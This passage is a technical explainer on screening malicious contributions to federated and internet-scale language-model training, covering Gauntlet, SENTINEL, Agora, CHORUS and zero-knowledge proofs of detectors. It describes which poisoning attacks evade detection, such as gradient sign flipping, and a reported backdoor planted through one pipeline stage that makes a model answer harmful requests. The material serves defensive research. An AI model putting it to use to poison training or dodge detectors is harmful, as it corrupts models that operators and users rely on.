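| EIFFeL | Fixed public tests of one update, such as its cosine with a public reference | More than about two-thirds honest |
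| Sums of groups | Median, Krum or clustering, applied to groups | Few contaminated groups |
| Trusted hardware | All of them | Sound hardware and an honest program |

FoolsGold and FLDetector need individual updates over many rounds, so they are fully usable only with trusted hardware. General-purpose cryptography could in principle run these detectors on hidden updates, but Lycklama and colleagues consider its overhead far too high.

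### Proving that the server ran the detector

Participants may also distrust the server. An excluded hospital cannot tell whether the detector flagged it or the operator wanted to remove a competitor. CustodianFL has the server produce a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the similarities, distances and exclusions correctly.

Han and colleagues make the proof cheaper by checking results instead of repeating calculations. To verify that a matrix $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$, the proof uses a random vector $v$ and checks that

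$$A(Bv) = Cv .$$

A wrong product is very unlikely to pass the check. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the check takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion. For a square root, the server supplies a whole number $x$, and the proof checks that the original number lies between $x^2$ and $(x+1)^2$.

On a cloud machine with 16 processor cores, the server took 33 seconds to produce the proof for a small image classifier and 100 seconds for a larger one. The proof is 128 bytes, and a participant can check it in 3 milliseconds. But these figures cover only the second-to-last layer, which has 7,936 of the small classifier's 1,199,882 parameters, and Han and colleagues recommend scoring the whole model to defend against adaptive attackers. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the proof for the whole small classifier would take about 83 minutes.

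The server still sees every participant's model, so the proof does not protect their privacy from it. The proof also hides the detection thresholds from participants, who can check that the server applied its rule but not whether the rule was fair. A server could also run the detector correctly on invented models. To prevent this, each participant must be able to confirm that the proof used the model it sent, for example by checking the proof against a commitment the participant made to that model earlier.

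### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much one participant can change the outcome of training. In its simplest form, it guarantees that adding or removing a participant changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The usual method clips every update to a fixed maximum length and adds random noise in proportion to that length.

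The same differential privacy guarantee also limits attackers. Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$ and a backdoor would appear by chance 1 per cent of the time. A single attacker can raise this to at most 2.7 per cent. For $k$ attackers the factor is $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so with five it is 148, which puts the bound above 100 per cent and makes it meaningless. Lycklama and colleagues expect noise to help against backdoors on rare inputs, because it makes rare examples harder to memorise. The noise also makes the model less accurate for honest participants with rare data.

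If the server adds noise after scoring the updates, detection is unaffected. If participants add it before sending, to hide their updates from the server, honest updates become much harder to distinguish from attacks. Suppose a model has a million parameters, honest updates have a length of 1, and each participant adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every parameter. The noise then has a length of $0.01 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$, and the server must accept updates about ten times as long as before.

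An attacker can leave out the noise and use the extra length for a harmful change. An honest update now has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own noise-free version, so an attacker who matches this cosine can use 99 per cent of the update's squared length for the harmful change. If 30 of 1,000 participants do this in the same direction, they can move the average by almost 0.3 instead of 0.03. The noise from honest participants doesn't prevent this, because it mostly cancels in the average and leaves a length of about 0.32 in random directions. Lycklama and colleagues add that noise strong enough to hide individual updates often makes the model too inaccurate to be useful.

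Secure aggregation lets each participant add much less noise, because only the sum needs protection. If the sum needs noise of length 10, each of 1,000 participants can add noise of length 0.32. Honest updates then have a length of about 1.05, so the server can keep its length limit almost as strict as before. This protection depends on participants adding their share. If half of them don't, the noise in the sum falls to 71 per cent of the intended length.

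## Screening contributions to language models trained over the internet

Secure aggregation hides updates to protect participants' private data. When strangers train a language model together, the data is usually public text from the web, so there is much less need to hide the updates. The operator can assign each participant a share of the text and test how that participant's update performs on it. A clean test set is also easy to obtain, while a group of hospitals might struggle to assemble one. Honest updates should differ less from one another than in federated learning, because each participant trains on a random sample of the same collection.

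Some projects pay participants, which attracts free riders. These projects may also let participants download one another's updates, so a free rider can copy a good update and submit it as their own. The operator therefore has to check for copying as well as sabotage.

The updates are also large. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters that strangers trained over the internet. At 32 bits per parameter, one full update would be 288 gigabytes. Participants therefore send only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, which reduces the update to about 2 gigabytes. They store the rest and carry most of it over to the next round.

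Compression makes it harder to compare updates. If two participants picked their 64 positions independently, they would have only one in common on average. Honest participants probably share more than that, because the same parameters tend to need changing, but cosine similarities and distances are still based on fewer shared values. An update may also contain changes left over from earlier rounds, so it doesn't reflect only the text the participant has just trained on.

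### Approved participants and open entry

An operator can avoid many of these problems by choosing who takes part. Approved participants trained both INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) and Psyche Consilience (40 billion) over the internet. INTELLECT-1 used at most 14 machines, with 112 GPUs in total. In a group that small, the operator can find out who runs each machine, so an unusual update is probably more often caused by a fault than an attack, as it is among hospitals.

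Participants needed no approval to help train Covenant-72B, although Lidin and colleagues expected each to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. The price of this hardware deters people from honestly training under many identities, but it is less of an obstacle to someone who sends updates without doing the work. Participants contributed under at least 70 registered identifiers. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identifier can change hands. But one person can hold several identifiers, so the number of independent people may have been smaller.

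### How Gauntlet tests an update

Covenant-72B used a screening system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had introduced with a smaller model. A *validator* takes the place of the server. In each round, it

1. measures how much a few randomly chosen updates reduce the model's loss,
2. checks whether those updates help more on the participants' assigned text than on other text,
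3. adds the results to a long-term ranking,
4. runs cheaper checks on a larger number of participants, and
5. combines everything into a score that determines who contributes to the model and how much each participant earns.

The first step is a form of the validation-loss scoring used by Zeno. Let $w$ be the shared model, $D$ a batch of text, and $\Delta$ the participant's pseudo-gradient, which is its update with the sign reversed. The loss score is

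$$s(D) = L(w, D) - L\big(w - \beta\,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta),\, D\big) .$$

If the loss on a random batch falls from 3.200 to 3.194, the score is 0.006. Lidin and colleagues set the step size $\beta$ below the learning rate because one participant's update is noisier than the average of many. With larger steps, the validator's rankings of participants became inconsistent.

The formula uses only the signs of the update because the shared model in that first run was also updated by signs. An update that is 100 times too long has the same signs as the correctly scaled version, so it gets the same loss score, although Lidin and colleagues expect participants who scale their updates badly to score poorly. A separate step has to deal with excessive length.

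### Catching copies with assigned text

To detect copying, the validator gives every participant a different batch of text in each round. The participant may train on additional text but has to include the assigned batch. An update should reduce the loss more on text that the participant trained on than on random text. The validator records +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and keeps a running average of the results:

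$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\,\mu + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(s(D_{\text{assigned}}) - s(D_{\text{random}})\big) .$$

If an honest participant passes this comparison 80 per cent of the time, its $\mu$ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A participant who copies someone else's update has not trained on its own assigned text, so it passes about half the time and its $\mu$ stays near zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the copier's average varies by about 0.23 around zero, so the validator could tell the two apart fairly reliably after a few dozen comparisons.

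Those comparisons take time to accumulate. In the first run, the validator tested five participants per round. With 25 participants, it would test each one once every five rounds on average, and a given participant would have an 11 per cent chance of going untested for ten rounds.

The comparison shows that an update fits the assigned text, but not how much work went into it. A participant with two identities could train once on both assigned batches and submit the same update twice, and both copies would fit their assigned text. Comparing the files would easily catch exact duplicates, but not slightly altered copies.

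Like other tests on clean data, this one is of little use against a backdoor, since a saboteur can train properly on the assigned text while also planting the backdoor.

### Rankings, quick checks and pay

Loss scores are hard to compare across rounds because an update that reduces the loss by 0.006 may be excellent late in training and poor at the start. Lidin and colleagues found that even in successive rounds, the same participant could get very different scores. They therefore treat each round as a game between the participants tested. The validator ranks them by their loss scores on random text and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games. A rating depends only on who did better than whom, so it remains meaningful as training slows down, but one participant still ranks first even when every update in the round is bad.

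The quick checks cover participants who sent nothing, missed the deadline or used the wrong format. They also test whether each participant is training from the current shared model. Each participant reports two parameter values from every tensor (a block of parameters), and the validator computes

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,w_i^{\text{validator}} - w_i^{\text{participant}}\,\big| ,$$

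where $N$ is the number of values and $\alpha$ the learning rate. In the first run, every parameter moved by exactly $\alpha$ per round, up or down, so the result is a rough count of the rounds by which a participant has fallen behind. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and an average difference of 0.004, the result is 4, which exceeds the limit of 3. This finds machines that have lost contact. It is weaker against a deliberate cheat, who can look up the correct values in the current model and report those.

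Each time a participant fails a quick check, the validator multiplies that participant's $\mu$ by 0.75. Two failures in a row leave 56 per cent of the original value, and five leave 24 per cent. The validator includes all current contributors in these checks, so one that stops working properly soon loses its place. If a participant's $\mu$ is already negative, however, the penalty improves its standing, since multiplying −0.40 by 0.75 gives −0.30.

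A participant's score is $\mu$ times its rating. In the first run, the top 15 participants contributed to the model with equal weight. To divide the money, the validator subtracts the lowest score from each of the others, squares the results and pays participants in proportion to the squares. If three participants are 3, 2 and 1 points above the lowest, they receive 64, 29 and 7 per cent of the money. Without squaring, they would receive 50, 33 and 17 per cent.

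Squaring is meant to discourage people from dividing their hardware among many identities, but it works only if scores rise quickly enough with computing power. Suppose someone with ten GPUs can register either ten participants, each scoring one point above the lowest score, or a single strong one. The ten participants earn ten shares in total. The strong participant earns more only if it scores at least 3.2 points above the lowest score, since 3.2 squared is about 10. Lidin and colleagues show that a participant with twice the data gets a higher rating, but they do not show whether the gain is large enough.

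The system also requires participants to trust one validator. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain on which several validators submit scores and stake tokens that they can lose if they behave dishonestly. But in the version Lidin and colleagues describe, the validator with the most tokens at stake decides who contributes and supplies the model that newcomers download.

### Two models trained with Gauntlet

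In the first run, which lasted 20,000 rounds, anyone with an internet connection could help train a model with 1.2 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. The finished model and a centrally trained model of similar size both scored 51.0 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible ending to a passage. Their scores on two other tests were within 0.5 percentage points of each other. Loss fell faster than in central training during the first half of the run, which Lidin and colleagues attribute to participants processing more text than required or tuning their settings. They estimate that participants used between 100 and 200 billion tokens (pieces of words), compared with 120 billion for the central model, so the similar scores do not show that the two methods were equally efficient.

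Lidin and colleagues also simulated three participants. One trained normally, one used twice as much text, and one paused for three rounds and then continued from an outdated model. Gauntlet's ratings separated all three, which confirms that it rewards extra work and detects a participant that has fallen behind. However, none of the three was trying to corrupt the model, and the paper does not report a detection rate for attackers or a test for backdoors.

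Gauntlet's developers acknowledge two gaps. Gauntlet may not recognise some malicious behaviour, and a single harmful update may enter the model before the participant's score falls. Their example of the second problem is an update with an extremely large magnitude. To prevent this, they rescale all updates to the same magnitude before averaging, so each of the 15 contributors has about 7 per cent of the influence. They write that this greatly reduced the effect of malicious or faulty participants, but give no figures.

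Each parameter in the shared model moves by the sign of the average update, so one participant can decide its direction when the others' values nearly cancel out, even if all updates have equal length. For example, if the 14 honest values for a parameter add up to +0.01 and the fifteenth participant sends −0.02, the parameter takes a full step down.

Covenant-72B followed in March 2026. Participants trained for 20 minutes per round, and the main training used about 1.1 trillion tokens. The validator scaled each update relative to the median length. If the median is 2, scaling an update of length 200 down to the median removes 99 per cent of its effect. With 17 contributors, its sender would then have about 6 per cent of the influence, like everyone else.

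On average, 24.4 participants sent an update in each round, and the validator used 16.9 of those updates. Lidin and colleagues deliberately kept more participants than they needed, so that someone could replace any who left, and they never used more than 20 updates at once. That limit alone must have excluded an average of at least 4.4 updates per round. Gauntlet can therefore have excluded an average of at most 3.1 per round for failed checks or poor quality, and there is no record of how many of those were malicious.

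The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of knowledge in school and professional subjects. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, an older model trained centrally on almost twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 per cent. On HellaSwag, the finished model scored 80.6 per cent and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3. These results show that open training can produce a competent model, but not that Gauntlet caught attacks. The scores might be the same if nobody had attacked, or if someone had planted a backdoor that ordinary tests don't trigger.

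Backdoors are a realistic concern with so few contributors. In *Attack of the Tails*, backdoors in an image classifier worked when attackers sent 1 per cent of the updates. A single participant who contributed to every round of Covenant-72B would have sent about 6 per cent, though language models of this size may respond differently.

### When participants hold different layers

With Gauntlet, each participant needs enough hardware to train the entire model. In *pipeline parallelism*, each participant holds only a few of the model's layers, which form a *stage*. The first stage processes a piece of text and passes the resulting numbers, called *activations*, to the next stage. The last stage produces a prediction and computes the loss. Gradients then travel back through the stages so that each can adjust its parameters. Several participants usually hold copies of the same stage and process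 different pieces of text.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report on Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer hardware, helped train it. Pluralis Research, the company behind the model, divided it into seven stages, which let people with ordinary graphics cards take part. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run.

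Under pipeline parallelism, no participant produces an update to the whole model, so a validator can't simply apply one and measure the loss. A detector also has to examine activations, because corrupted ones affect everyone further along the pipeline. If a participant in the third stage sends zeros, honest participants in later stages will compute strange results from them and may look malicious. Robust aggregation can still protect the averaging between copies of the same stage, but it doesn't apply to activations, because each stage needs the output for one particular piece of text, not an average over several.

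Agora limits what outside contributors can do. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, and only its own machines averaged the copies of a stage. A gatekeeper verified each newcomer's software before letting the newcomer join. Contributors whose downloaded model was out of date then spent 500 steps catching up, and their parameters were excluded from the average during that time. Avraham and colleagues introduced this delay to keep outdated parameters from slowing training, but it also postpones a newcomer's influence.

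Some of these controls depend on the participant's own machine. The software shuts itself down after a serious fault, such as invalid gradients, but an attacker could prevent the shutdown. It also counts the training examples that determine the participant's weight in the average, much as participants in federated averaging report the size of their own datasets. The software check therefore has to prevent participants from altering the program after they join, which is difficult on hardware they control.

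### SENTINEL

A few months earlier, researchers at the same company had designed a detector for pipeline parallelism. In *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), all activations and gradients pass through trusted machines between the stages, called verifiers. A verifier keeps a running average of what the copies of each stage have sent. At each step, the old average has a weight of 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients. Each participant works on different text, so its activations never match the average exactly. The verifier checks whether they differ from it by more than usual.

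It measures four distances:

- the average absolute difference between the values,
- the squared difference after rescaling both sets of values to the same mean and spread,
- the share of values with opposite signs, and
- the *sliced Wasserstein distance*, which compares how the values are distributed along random directions.

A participant is suspect if any of the four values exceeds its limit. The limits are a variant of Tukey's fences, calculated from the previous 100 steps, and the verifier flags any value further from the median than $k$ times the interquartile range. Tukey's fences are usually set 1.5 interquartile ranges from the quartiles. Measuring the same distance from the median is stricter, and would flag 4.3 per cent of normally distributed honest values instead of 0.7 per cent. Dolatabadi and colleagues adjust $k$ during training to keep the false positive rate low, for example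 under 1 per cent, which would require a $k$ of about 1.9 for normally distributed values.

When a verifier flags a participant, it warns the verifiers further along so that they don't flag honest participants for the resulting anomalies. It also sends the stored average gradient back through the affected part of the pipeline. Training continues, and the attacker sees no sign of having been detected.

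In the experiments, the verifier banned a participant after five violations, or at once if a distance was 100 times over its limit. A participant's count fell by one after 100 steps without a violation.

This forgiveness works only if honest participants rarely trigger an alarm. Suppose errors are independent and the violation count falls by one for every 100 clean steps in a row. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent per step, an honest participant gains one violation every 100 steps on average but loses only about 0.58, so its count will eventually reach five. Gains and losses balance at a false positive rate of roughly 0.7 per cent, so a target of just under 1 per cent would be too loose for a long training run. SENTINEL banned few honest participants in most of the tests, so the actual rate was probably much lower.

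### What SENTINEL catches and misses

In the main tests, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters for 5,000 steps. There were 16 stages with eight participants each, and two of the eight were malicious in the stages under attack. The table shows some of the results. A lower loss is better, and the loss without an attack was 3.82:

| Attack | Precision / recall | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without |
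|---|---|---|---|
| Activations set to zero | 100% / 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 89% / 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Noise added to activations | 85% / 92% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% / 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Subtle noise in gradients | 100% / 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| All gradient signs reversed | 0% / 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 1% of gradient signs flipped | 0% / 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

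SENTINEL stopped every attack that would have ruined the model. It missed all the attackers who changed the signs of gradients, including those who flipped 10 or 30 per cent of the signs. This is probably because gradients vary so much from one piece of text to the next that their running average is close to zero. Honest and reversed gradients therefore both agree in sign with the average only about half of the time. Flipping signs also leaves the size of the values unchanged, so none of the four distances changes much.

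The running average was essential for detecting outdated activations. In a separate test, precision and recall were both 100 per cent with it. When Dolatabadi and colleagues instead compared participants with the average from the same step, recall stayed at 100 per cent, but precision fell to 23 per cent and the loss rose to 6.25. Flagging everybody would give about the same precision if a quarter of participants were malicious. However, an average of eight values is a weak alternative because one attacker can shift it considerably, so a median would have been a stronger comparison.

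Using several distances also helped. All four together achieved 84 per cent precision and 92 per cent recall against a mixture of attacks by three of the eight participants in each stage. The best single distance, the absolute difference, achieved 71 per cent precision and 89 per cent recall. The model's loss rose to 8.88 when the share of opposite signs was used alone.

Results were less consistent with larger models. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, SENTINEL missed every participant who added noise to activations. When attackers sent outdated activations, it caught all of them, but more than 60 per cent of the participants it flagged were honest. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 participants, its precision was 95 per cent and its recall 69 per cent under mixed attacks.

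Dolatabadi and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which participants kept their own running average and used it to disguise a gradual shift. SENTINEL caught all of the attackers. Without SENTINEL, the same attack raised the loss to 7.8, so it was still crude. Attackers who shifted the average more slowly, by a small amount each round, would better test this weakness.

### Whether missed attacks are harmless

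Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that an attack small enough to escape detection has a negligible effect on training. They prove that, under certain conditions, the model still approaches a point where training would normally settle, with an error proportional to the detection limit. Undetected attacks could do more harm when honest gradients vary widely, because the limit must then be higher and the theorem allows a correspondingly larger error.

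The results only partly support the claim. No missed attack made training collapse, but flipping 1 per cent of gradient signs raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.99, which is a 19 per cent increase in perplexity. SENTINEL made no difference to this increase. In the 4-billion-parameter test, the loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67, a 5 per cent increase in perplexity. These increases may be tolerable, but they are not negligible in a project that pays for computing power to reduce the loss.

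SENTINEL also requires several conditions that an open project may not meet. The verifiers and the participants who hold the first and last stages must be trustworthy. Only honest participants may take part in the first 1,000 steps, a fifth of the training in these tests. Dolatabadi and colleagues reply that operators often start training on their own machines before admitting the public. They also point out that a verifier costs only about $0.15 an hour to rent, compared with $1.21 for a machine that trains part of the model.

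The most demanding condition is an honest majority in every stage. In the main tests, Dolatabadi and colleagues placed the same number of attackers in each stage under attack. Random assignment would be less even. If each participant has a 25 per cent chance of being malicious, a stage with eight participants has an 11 per cent chance of being at least half malicious. Among 14 such stages, this would happen in at least one 82 per cent of the time. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment is safe if the number of attackers is below a certain limit. For $p$ stages of $d$ participants each, and an accepted risk of $\epsilon$, the limit is

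$$\frac{dp}{2} - p\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\,\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}} .$$

With 16 stages, eight participants per stage and a risk of 1 per cent, the theorem's limit on the number of attackers is negative, so it guarantees nothing. With 100 participants per stage, the limit is 493 attackers among 1,600 participants, or 31 per cent. Random assignment therefore protects large projects much better than small ones.

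### Backdoors in shared language models

The claim that missed attacks do little harm is about disruption to training, and Dolatabadi and colleagues explicitly exclude backdoors from SENTINEL's scope. The verifiers also check only what passes between stages, not the parameters that copies of the same stage average with one another.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed that a participant who held one middle stage of a 1-billion-parameter model could plant a backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests, with almost no effect on validation loss. They did not test SENTINEL, so it is unknown whether SENTINEL's distances would have revealed the attack. They fine-tuned an existing model, which takes far less time than training one from scratch, so a backdoor has less time to fade.

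*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured result for a defence against backdoors in a different setting, where organisations fine-tune a language model together without a central server. Each organisation trains a small add-on to the model, called an adapter, and exchanges it with its neighbours. A single attacker could make its neighbours' models refuse any request that contained a secret trigger.

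Their defence, CHORUS, lets each organisation compare the behaviour of its neighbours' adapters with that of its own and reject suspicious ones before combining them, without knowing the backdoor's trigger. Among the attacker's neighbours, the backdoor's average success rate fell from 48–63 per cent to at most 2.2 per cent. Rejecting exactly the right participants would have lowered the rate further by no more than 0.6 percentage points. Each organisation has its own adapter that it can trust, but in pipeline parallelism, a participant with only a few layers has no complete model to use for such a comparison.

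### Repeating part of the work

Because the text is public and the operator assigns it, a validator can also repeat a participant's work and compare the results. If they match, the participant followed the program. The comparison would expose sabotage, free riding and backdoors in manipulated updates, but it wouldn't find poisoned text that was already in the public collection.

Dolatabadi and colleagues compare SENTINEL with an earlier proposal in which half of the participants repeat the work of the other half. This duplication catches every attacker without false alarms but halves the speed of training, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second in their example. On the same task, SENTINEL ran at full speed with a precision of 92 per cent and a recall of 87 per cent.

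The validator can save computation by checking only a random sample of the work. If it repeats 5 per cent, a participant who cheats in every round has a 90 per cent chance of being caught within 45 rounds. That may be enough to deter free riders. If cheating saves a participant one token per round, a penalty of more than 20 tokens for each detected cheat would make cheating unprofitable on average, provided that participants deposit the money in advance and can't avoid the penalty by leaving.

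Sampling is much less effective against sabotage. Dolatabadi and colleagues note that some attacks can damage a model within a few steps. If an attack needs three steps, a 5 per cent sample has only a 14 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Even if the validator held back every update until it had checked the sample, it would still accept most of the harmful ones.

Exact repetition also requires everyone to follow the same instructions. Lidin and colleagues reject it for Gauntlet because they want participants to use more text or better settings if they can, and a check for identical results would flag these improvements as cheating. They raise this objection to *proof-of-learning*, in which a validator repeats selected parts of a participant's training, and to Verde, a system for verifying machine-learning computations by untrusted parties. In Covenant-72B, the validator would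 also need each participant's stored leftovers from earlier rounds, since these affect the next update.

Even honest machines may produce slightly different results from the same instructions, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can affect the rounding. For example, a computer that keeps four digits rounds 1,000 plus 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1,001. Different GPUs may add the same numbers in different orders, and many training steps can amplify the differences.

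The validator therefore has to accept results that are close but not identical, so someone must again choose a threshold. Repeating the work on the same type of GPU with the same software makes the results closer. This is fairly practical when most participants use similar data-centre machines, as in Covenant-72B, but much harder with hundreds of different home computers.
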